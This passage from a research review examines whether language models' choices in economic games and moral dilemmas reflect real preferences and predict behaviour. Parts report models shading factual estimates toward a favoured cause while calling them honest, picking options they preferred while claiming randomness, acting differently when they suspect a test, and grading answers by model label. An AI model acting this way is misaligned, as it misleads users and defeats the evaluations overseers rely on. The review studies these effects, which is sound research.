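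GPT-5.1 arguably matches the human trend better. Its offers also fell as the stake rose across the four levels that people faced, though they started twice as high as people's and fell by 8 percentage points rather than 12. The study classes it as inconsistent because its offers rose again at 200,000 rupees, a stake with no human data. As dictator, however, GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. A preference that changed smoothly with the stake would not produce that dip.

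Researchers should look at the whole pattern of offers across stakes, because the slope alone can mislead. A regression on Opus 4.1's offers gives almost the same slope as the human data, a fall of about 4 or 5 points for each tenfold rise in the stake. Yet its offers rose sharply from 20 to 200 rupees and then collapsed at 2,000.

### Stated wealth and a request to act human

Andersen and colleagues found no clear difference in offers between participants who had earned money in an earlier task and those who had not. But nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees. In Polachek and colleagues' regressions, offers fell by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, and by 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The effect was only 1 to 2 points for Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

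A lower offer isn't necessarily irrational, because a player with savings can more easily bear the loss if the offer is rejected. But the villagers did not lower their offers. Part of the difference may be that they had earned the money some time before, while the models read about it in the second sentence of the prompt, where it may have looked like information they were supposed to use.

Polachek and colleagues also tested an instruction to imitate people. Every prompt began with "Respond to the following prompt as if you are human", and in a second version of the ultimatum game they repeated the request near the end. The repetition added no information, but it raised Kimi's offers by 30 percentage points, Opus 4.1's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15. Offers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 barely changed. Sonnet 4.5's offers fell, and it offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers, whatever the stake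 or its stated wealth.

The request did not reliably make the models more like the people in the experiment. Opus 4.1 had offered about 20% on average, nearly the same as the villagers' 19%, and the repeated request raised its average to about 40%. That is typical of ultimatum games in general, but not of people who had read these instructions. The word "human" may have led the model to reproduce the textbook result. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this explanation. One published example mentions that real proposers often offer 30% to 50% and that the instructions favoured one rupee, and ends with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20.

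### Stories and numbers

Experimenters can also describe the same incentives through a story or a table of payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes stories based on simple two-player games. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister and a rival state each decide whether to limit or accelerate work on autonomous weapons, and accelerating counts as defecting. Other stories follow the game of Chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both suffer badly if neither gives way.

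The stories already described in words how good each outcome was for each side. When Cobben and colleagues added the payoffs as numbers, the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 10.6 percentage points less often in these two games. They reached an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only their own choice, 7.7 points more often. The GPT-5 models were among those that changed most. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast changed in the opposite direction.

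Removing the stories had a much larger effect. Given only the numbers of a prisoner's dilemma, the models made the selfish equilibrium choice 91% of the time on average. With only the stories, both players cooperated in 47% of cases. This comparison is weaker evidence of inconsistency than adding numbers to an unchanged story, because removing the story also removes the soldiers and civilians whom an arms race would endanger. A player who cares about them has a reason to cooperate in the story but not in a table of points.

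Retelling a game as a different story sometimes barely changes how much a model gives. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game together for 15 rounds. Each copy could choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The researchers also retold the game as a "community project" in which members "invest" tokens. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens under the original description and 94% under the new one. It also contributed at least 92% when they changed how much the pot multiplied contributions or how punishment worked.

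This is real stability, although a model that already contributes nearly everything can't move much higher. The same story did affect the reasoning model o1-mini, which contributed a quarter of the tokens or less in 46% of its decisions, down from 69%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reasonably say that it still cooperated far less than Llama. However, the story was not entirely neutral, since players were told to think about what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". It was also run only once per model, so chance may explain part of the change.

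*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) found another stable case in a bluffing game. Each player saw a secret number from 1 to 6 and announced a number at least as high, which the opponent could challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on 58% to 59% of low numbers whether the rules came as a narrative, a formal description or a bare list of payoffs. But GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of them under the narrative and on 65% to 67% under the other two. The paper's first release had reported that both models stopped bluffing when the description changed. Those zeros appeared because the analysis software wrongly recorded missing data as no bluffs, so an apparent framing effect may not come from the model.

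### A suggested number

Software often fills in a default value before the user makes a choice. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether such defaults affect seven models in two group games. In the first game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. The group does best if each takes about 11 or 12, but players who consider only their own payoff end up taking about 18 each. In the second, players contribute to a common project that succeeds only if contributions reach a threshold.

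Montero-Porras and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the models, so differences between wordings are not sampling noise. They measured the effect of a default as

pull = P(default value, when suggested) − P(same value, when nothing is suggested).

A suggestion to take 26 tokens is a particularly clear test because 26 is good for neither the group nor a selfish player. Qwen3.5 9B chose 26 with a probability of 90% when the prompt included the sentence "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." The probability fell to zero when the sentence was "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." Both sentences leave the choice open, though the second puts more weight on the player's own preference.

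The more permissive wording also had the weakest effect on average. Pull in the resource game was 0.42, compared with 0.53 to 0.70 for the other three wordings. In the threshold game it was 0.15, compared with 0.32 to 0.43. Limiting the models' choices to 0, 15 or 30 also reduced the effect of defaults.

Some models were consistent across wordings. Under every wording, GPT-5.1 chose the suggested 26 at least 92% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B almost never chose it. In the threshold game, defaults had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 or Gemma 4 31B, regardless of how Montero-Porras and colleagues phrased them.

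Llama 3.3 70B was sensitive to some changes of framing but not others, so a stable result in one test is weak evidence of stability in another. Explicit payoffs did not change its play in Cobben and colleagues' games, and neither did the community story in the public goods game. But when the suggested number was 18, its probability of choosing 18 was 99% under a neutral wording and zero under the permissive one.

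### Whether people shift in the same way

People also respond to framing. Psychologists found that people cooperated more in the same prisoner's dilemma when its name suggested a community than when it suggested a market. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) traces many such effects to language, and proposes that economists treat preferences as depending on both an outcome and its description. On this view, a model whose generosity depends on the description may still have preferences. This argument does not cover Gemini's different treatment of "BTC" and "Bitcoin", unless the model associates the two names with different situations.

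Models have responded similarly to friendly descriptions. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) set the same games in a business meeting or in a conversation between friends who wanted a compromise. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) later estimated from the published charts that, in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4's cooperation rose from 0% in the business setting to about 99% among friends, Llama 2's from 3% to 91%, and GPT-3.5's from 9% to 32%. GPT-4's behavior did not change in a game where cooperating was best for everyone, so the setting mattered most when the players' interests conflicted.

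The direction matches the human result, and GPT-4's shift is nearly the largest possible. However, the phrase "friends who want a compromise" gives the player a goal, which a change of name alone does not. The models are also old, and newer ones may shift less.

The other comparisons are mixed. People and GPT-5.1 both lowered their offers as stakes rose across the range that people faced, but most of the models did not. Stated wealth changed many models' offers but not people's. Defaults moved people and models in the same direction, and Montero-Porras and colleagues report that the models' shifts were at least as large as people's. Among people, the effect faded over later rounds once the default was gone. Each model made only one decision, so it is unknown whether the effect would fade for models too.

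Comparing the size of human and model shifts can also mislead, because a human result is an average over many people. If a friendlier name leads three people in ten to cooperate instead of defecting, cooperation rises by 30 points, but each of those three has changed their choice completely. A single model whose cooperation rate goes from 0% to 99% is more like one of those three people than the whole group. A fairer comparison would give people and many different models the same two descriptions and count how many in each group switch.

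## Whether the choices predict what a model does

Economists treat a gift as evidence of generosity because the giver gives something up. A person who gives away $4 of $10 keeps $6, but a model ends up with no money whatever it answers, and it doesn't remember the game afterwards. This makes it hard to say what is lost when a model gives money away, or who loses it. "You" in the prompt could mean the model, the assistant character it plays, the company that sells access to it, or a user whose money it is handling. Giving away half looks generous if the money belongs to the model, but may be a breach of duty if it belongs to the user.

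Hypothetical stakes also weaken some tests on people, but experimenters can make the stakes real by paying the participants. The problem is worse with models, because it isn't clear that anything could serve as a real stake for them.

### Paying a model in tokens

In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) tried to give models a real stake in their choices. OpenAI charges for its models by the token, so the researchers promised to buy tokens for using a model, with the number depending on its answers. They tested four OpenAI models in December 2022, of which text-davinci-003 was the most capable.

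In the first task, the model's choice affected nobody else. One prompt let the model accept up to X tokens, and another let it refuse up to X, with X ranging from 10 to 1,000. A player who wants tokens should write X when accepting and 0 when refusing, so a model that always repeats the largest number would fail the refusal prompt. Text-davinci-003 chose the highest payoff in 92% of trials, compared with 16% to 19% for the three smaller models.

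In the dictator games, text-davinci-003 gave a median of 32% to 36% of its tokens to other AI models, 22% to the experimenter and 24% to a charity. The smaller models' median gifts were 1% or less.

The accepting and refusing task makes it harder to dismiss text-davinci-003's gifts as random, but it doesn't show that the tokens were worth anything to the model. When the experimenter buys tokens, OpenAI receives the money and the experimenter gets to use the model. A model that had only learned how self-interested characters behave would also have asked for the maximum.

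The difference between recipients is ambiguous for the same reason. The larger gifts to other AI models, which Johnson and Obradovich compare with favouritism towards relatives, could also have come from a model that put its developer's income first. Those recipients were all OpenAI models, so tokens shared with them still brought OpenAI revenue, while the experimenter and the charity received money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

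The dictator games had no unpaid version for comparison, but the earlier trust game in Johnson and Obradovich's *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (2022) did. Text-davinci-003 could take X tokens for certain or let the experimenter decide how many it got, from zero to 3X. It trusted the experimenter in 103 of 110 games when promised tokens, but in only 26 of 110 when the prompt described the payoffs as hypothetical. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more uniform wording, the counts were 77 and 45. The gap fell from 70 percentage points to 29, so wording may explain part of the original effect. The size of the stake, from $5.30 to $16.20, made no clear difference.

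The paid and unpaid games differ only in the text the model is given. The model can't check whether anyone has bought the tokens, and Johnson and Obradovich were still buying them when they wrote the paper, because OpenAI limited the rate of purchases. Human participants also have to trust the experimenter, but they will notice if the money doesn't arrive. The method therefore measures how a model responds to being told that the stakes are real, which is another kind of framing.

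### Dividing someone else's money

A more realistic question is how a model should divide money that belongs to someone else. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US what would be appropriate. In one experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated eleven ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game. Half of them read that a person had made the split, and the others read that the person had delegated it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating, so the ratings reflect what people believe others approve of.

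People judged offers from a model to be less appropriate than offers from a person, although the most common response did not change. In the ultimatum game, they thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a person. They objected no more to a machine rejecting an offer than to a person rejecting one.

People don't seem to excuse a low offer just because a machine made it. But the ratings measure a social norm, and the person who delegated the decision may want something else. Someone who approves of even splits may still object when an assistant gives half of their money to a stranger. Generous giving in the dictator game could therefore reassure the people a model deals with but worry its user.

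### Principles, reasons and choices

Even without real stakes, researchers can check whether a model's answers agree with its other choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' general principles with their decisions in particular situations. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten paraphrases. They then gave the models specific situations, such as controlling a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits somebody else.

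Their measure is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it follows it. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time but follows it 50% of the time, the difference is 0.4. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about fairness, it was smaller, at 0.20 and 0.25 respectively.

Some of these differing answers are compatible with each other. In one version of the car story, swerving kills two people instead of one, and someone who would sacrifice one person for five can consistently refuse to sacrifice two. Another general question asks whether people value looks over money in a partner, while the specific version asks the model to choose a partner as a character called Peter. The model can believe that most people want one thing and still have Peter choose the other.

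Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability p that each patient was ill. Separately, the models had to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. If a missed illness costs F and a false alarm costs A, and deferring is not an option, a consistent doctor diagnoses illness when

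p × F > (1 − p) × A.

Suppose a model's answers rate missing an illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose illness whenever the probability of illness is above 20%. If it does so only above 50%, its decisions weight the two errors equally.

Yamin and colleagues found that the costs implied by a model's decisions described its behaviour substantially better than the costs it stated. All the models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, had trouble describing the costs behind their own decisions and adopting costs that a user specified. The comparison favours the implied costs, because the researchers estimated them from decisions of the same kind.

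A model's explanation of a single choice is also unreliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), language models chose between two options that differed in four attributes. For example, two drugs might differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep to the treatment. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new ones. When asked which attribute had mattered most, the language models named the same one as the statistical model only 61% of the time. Random guessing would match it 25% of the time, so the explanations carry some information. The statistical model may also have identified the wrong attribute in some cases.

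These results favour the revealed-preference approach over asking models what they value, but they come from predicting choices from very similar choices. A dictator-game score has to predict behaviour in situations that look quite different from the game.

### Choices that a model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the choices Gu and colleagues call "revealed" are still hypothetical, because no real car is involved. In their own experiments, 20 models from ten companies had to choose a task and then do it in the same reply, with the choice on the first line.

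One experiment let models choose between a short version of a task and one exactly twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. When output length was the same, models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

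In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but the researchers wrote 20 to match the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly every model preferred these 20 to the rest. The models tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgments or product recommendations. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The researchers estimated that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

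A third experiment used tasks from real occupations. The models chose professional and technical tasks most often and real estate tasks least often. The researchers stopped each reply after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

A model that picks the long list has to write it out, so its choice has a consequence that choices in a dictator game lack. This doesn't show that the work is a burden to the model. Wang and colleagues avoid that question by using "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose. Response bias also remained. In the question experiment, six of the 20 models were so biased towards the option in one position that they would pick it at least 76% of the time when the two questions were equally attractive. The researchers removed this effect when they calculated the preferences.

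The experiments support the claim that models have dispositions, including some that their developers probably didn't intend. They don't show that hypothetical answers predict these dispositions, because the researchers didn't also ask the models which tasks they would choose. None of the choices involved sharing money or harming anyone. But the models' reluctance to take on ethical questions is relevant to trolley problems, which force a verdict that many models would avoid giving if they could.

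### From preferences to advice and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether preferences measured in one conversation predict behaviour in another. They asked five leading models to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible recipients of a donation. The rankings from these choices closely matched those the models gave when asked to rank the whole list, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

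In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two entities should receive a donation. The advice correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 of the entities, their allocations correlated with those preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they preferred less.

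This is the best evidence that a model's answers can predict something that matters to users. However, the questions were very similar, since recommending a charity is only a small step from preferring it. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

Preferences predicted the quality of the models' work much less well. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn a donation for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the donation went to an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference.

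Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect how much effort they put into writing tasks. *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a forum post about the experiment, explains that people show they value one outcome over another by working harder for it, but a model that only chooses between two outcomes has no opportunity to do this.

Seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The rankings that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to these choices correctly predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome went with which. Zhou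 and Ackerman also tried three changes to the prompt that did not depend on the model's own ranking:

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well | No encouragement | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

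The models' preferences between outcomes did not make them try harder. This can't be because they were already doing their best, since they did better work when the prompt urged them to.

The preferences may still be real. A translator may prefer one charity to another and still do equally good work whichever one benefits. Developers presumably want assistants to work that way too. The harmful outcomes did lower quality, so the models did not ignore consequences altogether. But a model that chooses to save the larger group in a dilemma won't necessarily work harder when more lives depend on the result.

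### Sharing on paper and in group games

The most relevant comparison for the dictator game comes from Abels and colleagues, who gave models simple allocation tasks and three group games. They tested models with assigned personas, as well as three mid-sized models without any instructions about what to value. They represented each model's concern for its partner as a number a, the share of weight it puts on the partner's payoff rather than its own.

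In the allocation tasks, all three models gave their partner's payoff about the same weight as their own (a was about 0.5). In every group game, a was close to zero, meaning they gave the other players' payoffs almost no weight.

The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner. If a is 0.5, a token is worth 0.5 when kept and 0.7 when contributed, so the player should contribute everything. If a is zero, those values become 1 and 0.6, so the player should keep everything. A researcher who saw only the allocation tasks would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

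The gap remained in the last round, when the models had no future moves to consider, so failure to plan ahead does not explain it. In all three games, the models earned more for themselves than their answers in the allocation tasks predicted.

Explicit instructions did not always close such gaps. When instructed through a persona to care only about the environment, the models gave it an estimated weight of 0.95 in the allocation tasks but 0.42 in a game about a shared resource, on a scale from 0 to 1.

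Games also predict people's conduct only weakly, so tests of people have the same problem. The comparison between allocation tasks and group games is limited because the group games also used no real money and Abels and colleagues tested only three models. The models may have treated the allocation tasks as questions about fairness and the group games as contests to win. If so, a dictator-game score would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in a negotiation.

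### The Donation Bet

All of these tests openly ask a model to make a choice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether values influence a model's answers to questions that are supposed to be purely factual. In their Donation Bet, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the total number of spots on the world's giraffes. The user also mentions a bet with a friend. They will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain threshold, and to a bad one otherwise.

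The threshold is the model's own median answer when the prompt doesn't mention a bet. An unbiased model should therefore land above it about half the time. Betley and colleagues also reversed the rule so that low estimates paid the good cause, which cancels out any general pull towards high or low numbers. They defined

bias = 2 × (share of estimates that pay the good cause − 0.5).

The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about 90% of their estimates paid the good cause. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58% of estimates. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude. GPT-5.6's bias may also be lower because it has a weaker preference about the outcome, rather than because it is better at keeping its values out of its answers.

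In one example, an estimate above 40 million would pay the bad cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it lowering its estimate from 54 million spots to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. A user who believed this would think the bet had not affected the final number. Qwen and Gemini models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for an estimate that would pay the good cause.

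This is better evidence of a value than an even split in a dictator game, because the task did not look like a moral test. The user wanted accurate answers about giraffes, and nothing prompted the model to show generosity, but it still favored the good cause.

It is less clear which value the test measures. A user who mentions a good cause may seem to want it to win, so the bias could come from a tendency to please the user. To test this, Betley and colleagues changed the bet so that the estimate decided whether the user or the friend picked the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause, so that tendency may explain part of the effect. The bias was also at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. This result can't be due to concern for charity, though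 it might reflect a tendency to spare people embarrassment.

Another of their tests connects stated preferences with behaviour more directly. The models rated leisure activities and later, in a separate conversation, had to pick one of two at random for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated highly, even when they could have used a clock tool to choose at random. They usually presented the result as random.

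Together with the donation advice, these results suggest that a model's preferences have the most influence where it has to exercise judgment and no one can easily check the answer, and less influence on how well it does a task with a clear standard of success.

### When the prompt looks like a test

Betley and colleagues also added a note to the Donation Bet saying that the prompt was an evaluation, and the bias fell on average. Without the note, most models recognised the bet as an attempt to influence them, but only the open models identified the prompt as a test. Such remarks appeared only about 5% of the time in the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, though a model could notice a test without mentioning it.

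A model can probably recognize a trolley problem as a test without being told, because users rarely face one and the case appears many times in training data. The same is true of a stranger's offer of $10 to divide with "Player B".

Suppose a model gives away 50% of the money when it thinks it is in a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it recognises the dictator game as a test 90% of the time, its average gift in the experiment is 47%. If only 5% of real payments look like tests to it, its average gift in use is 21.5%. The experimental result would be perfectly repeatable but more than twice the average gift in use.

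The forum post *Stated Values, Revealed Habits* argues that tests of how models tend to behave generally have this problem. When a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, it gives the "correct" answer more often in the test, and its score no longer predicts what it does elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues reply that their own experiments are less vulnerable, because a model that suspects a test still has to do the task it chooses, and it's hard to guess whether researchers would prefer the short list or the long one. This is a reasonable defence of their experiments but not of the dictator game, where splitting the money obviously looks better than keeping it all. Trolley problems are somewhere in between, because people disagree about the right verdict but a cautious answer or a refusal may still look safest.

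The problem can be overstated. Bin Tareaf found that whether a model could name a game did not predict how it played. A model can also name the dictator game without believing that the present conversation is an experiment, and the evaluation note changed only that belief. The Donation Bet result doesn't show how much awareness of a test changes answers to a trolley problem, or in which direction.

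Observation affects people in a similar way, since they give less when even the experimenter cannot find out what they did. With a model, the question itself can reveal the test even when the observer is hidden, so researchers can hide the measurement inside an ordinary request, as the Donation Bet does.

The rest of the prompt also has to resemble ordinary use. The system prompt from Anthropic's chat product often greatly reduced the bias that Betley and colleagues found in Claude models. A test without it may therefore misrepresent what users of that product would see.

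### Acting out the split

None of these studies compares a model's dictator-game or trolley answers with what the same model does when it controls a payment system or a machine. One of the closest is an exploratory experiment in which Betley and colleagues had models use tools to transfer money. The models put more effort into completing the transfer when they favoured the recipient. This result differs from Zhou and Ackerman's on writing and Slama and colleagues' on tasks with tools, so the experiment needs repeating. It also measures how hard a model works to deliver money, not how much it decides to give.

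Betley and colleagues also had coding agents grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled as GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. An agent's preferences can therefore affect what other parties receive, but the researchers did not test whether its answers in an economic game would have predicted this bias.

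If most models split the money evenly in the dictator game, comparing them would be a poor way to find out whether the game predicts conduct, because scores that hardly differ can't predict differences in conduct. Testing one model with many recipients, as Slama and colleagues did with donations, would be more informative. A researcher could ask the model how much it would give each of 72 recipients in a dictator game. In separate sessions that don't mention a game, the model would use a payment tool to handle refunds or bonuses for the same recipients. If the recipients who were given more in the game also received more through the tool, the game would have predicted some of the model's behavior.

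That would show whether the model favours the same recipients in both settings, but not whether it is generous overall. A test of generosity would have to take the payments from an account the model has a reason to protect, such as its user's. The researcher would have to decide in advance whether giving away more of the user's money counts as generosity or as a failure to do the job.

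## What happens to the scores when a model is trained or altered

Most of the evidence comes from observing models as their developers released them. Models that give more in a game may also behave better elsewhere, but something else, such as skill at following instructions, could cause both. Changing the model is a stronger test. If a dictator-game score tracks a disposition to be generous, a change that makes a model more generous should raise its score, and training a model to score higher should also change how it treats people in tasks that look nothing like the game. If only the score changes, the model has learned to play the game without becoming more generous.

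### Reasoning models contribute less

Developers train reasoning models to solve hard problems, but as a by-product, this training can have a large effect on how much the models share. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them all or put them all into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the players. Each model played each game 100 times.

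| Model | Contributed in the public goods game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 16% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 100% | 41% |
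| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% | 96% | 32% |

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by keeping its points while they contributed. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar gap in their public goods game, in which each copy of a model received 20 tokens per round. Llama 3.3 70B contributed nearly all of its tokens, about as much as people did in the experiment the researchers adapted, where the average was 18.3. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 14 or 15. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4.

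In the optional group that allowed sanctions, a member could spend one token to give another member one token, or to take three away. Llama joined this group almost every time and o1-mini 28% of the time. People had punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Each player would have earned 52 tokens a round if everyone had contributed everything, and 40 if nobody had contributed. The copies of o1-mini averaged only 39.8 because they free-rode.

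Giving sometimes rose with more reasoning. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning setting from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although they could afford only one run at the high setting.

### Changed values or a better reading of the payoffs

One explanation is that training for reasoning makes models more selfish. Another is that only the reasoning models worked out that contributing would lose them points.

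The best evidence for the second explanation involves no training. Li and Shirado told GPT-4o to write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. It contributed 96% of the time with one step and 33% of the time with 15. The model was the same in both conditions, so cooperation can collapse without a change in values. In one trial, GPT-4o ended its steps with a reminder to ensure self-interest, although the prompt had given it no goal.

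Other signs suggest that the ordinary models' cooperation did not depend on the payoffs. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that GPT-4o cooperated at much the same rate when they changed the payoffs, as though it followed a rule of cooperating whenever possible. In one published example from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama's explanation for contributing all 20 tokens was partly that this would maximise its own payoff. In a group of seven, each token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the player who gives it, so the claim is false unless rewards from the other players make up the difference.

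Understanding the payoffs correctly doesn't determine whether a player should contribute. In Li and Shirado's game, a player who contributes loses 50 points, and the other three gain 150 between them. Someone who understands this should still contribute if they value another player's point more than a third as much as their own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the cleanest comparison in the table because the same model was tested with reasoning on and off, and it still contributed 93% of the time with reasoning on.

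Misunderstanding can't explain the dictator game results either. Giving fell in all four pairs, though every point a dictator gives away is obviously a point lost. For o1 and Gemini, giving fell much less than contributions in the public goods game did, which fits the idea that misunderstanding accounts for part of the drop in their contributions.

The results best fit a change in how the models interpret the task. When they reason, many seem to treat an economic game as a problem whose correct answer is the most points for "you". That isn't quite a change of values, but it would have the same effect on a negotiation where the model reasons the same way. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later training may have changed the pattern.

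### Training on the games themselves

Researchers can also reward a model directly for how it plays. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt never named the game and called the two options "action1" and "action2". The opponent copied the model's previous move. After each batch of moves, the software adjusted the model to make highly rewarded moves more likely.

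One copy of the model, the "selfish" one, earned its own points, and another, the "utilitarian" one, earned the sum of both players' points. A "deontological" copy lost 3 points whenever it defected against an opponent who had just cooperated, and otherwise earned nothing. Each copy learned more or less what its reward encouraged: the selfish one defected, the utilitarian one cooperated, and the deontological one almost never defected against a cooperator. Moral rewards could also partly undo earlier selfish training.

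Tennant and colleagues then tested the copies on four other two-player games, with new names for the actions. The deontological rule carried over well. The utilitarian copy cooperated in every game whatever its opponent did, including one in which the highest joint payoff requires defecting. It had learned to cooperate, which maximises the joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than to maximise the joint payoff in general.

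The trained copies also made similar choices in three prompts that offered the same two actions but no payoffs. They may have applied the moral lesson outside the games, or they may have learned to prefer certain action names. Tennant and colleagues found support for the second explanation when they swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" and the model's behaviour changed. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too alike to prove generalisation.

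Lu and colleagues went further from the training game. They gave GPT-4o 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. A "rational" version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. A "moral" version learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy:

U = 0.5 × (payoff against the expected opponent) + 0.5 × (payoff if the opponent plays as I do).

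In one of their examples, each player gets 81 if both cooperate. A second mover who betrays a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. If everyone did this, a player who took each role half the time would average 62 in such encounters, which is less than 81, so the second half of the formula favours cooperating.

The training only partly carried over to other games. The rational version never cooperated as second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, but it returned money 55% of the time in the trust game, where the receiver faces nearly the same choice. In the ultimatum game, it rejected an offer of 15 points in all 50 sessions, although rejecting left it with 10. A player who cares only about its own points would keep the money in the trust game and accept the offer in the ultimatum game.

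Outside these games, Lu and colleagues asked about a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. The rational version, the moral version and the original GPT-4o all called swerving to save the pedestrians the moral choice in all 200 sessions. Training changed the rational version's willingness to buy such a car, but not this moral judgment. Asked to imagine riding with a relative, the rational version rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 20 out of 100, while the other two rated theirs at about 66.

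The difference is hard to interpret as self-interest, though, because the rational version scored zero on willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers. A selfish buyer travelling with family should want that car.

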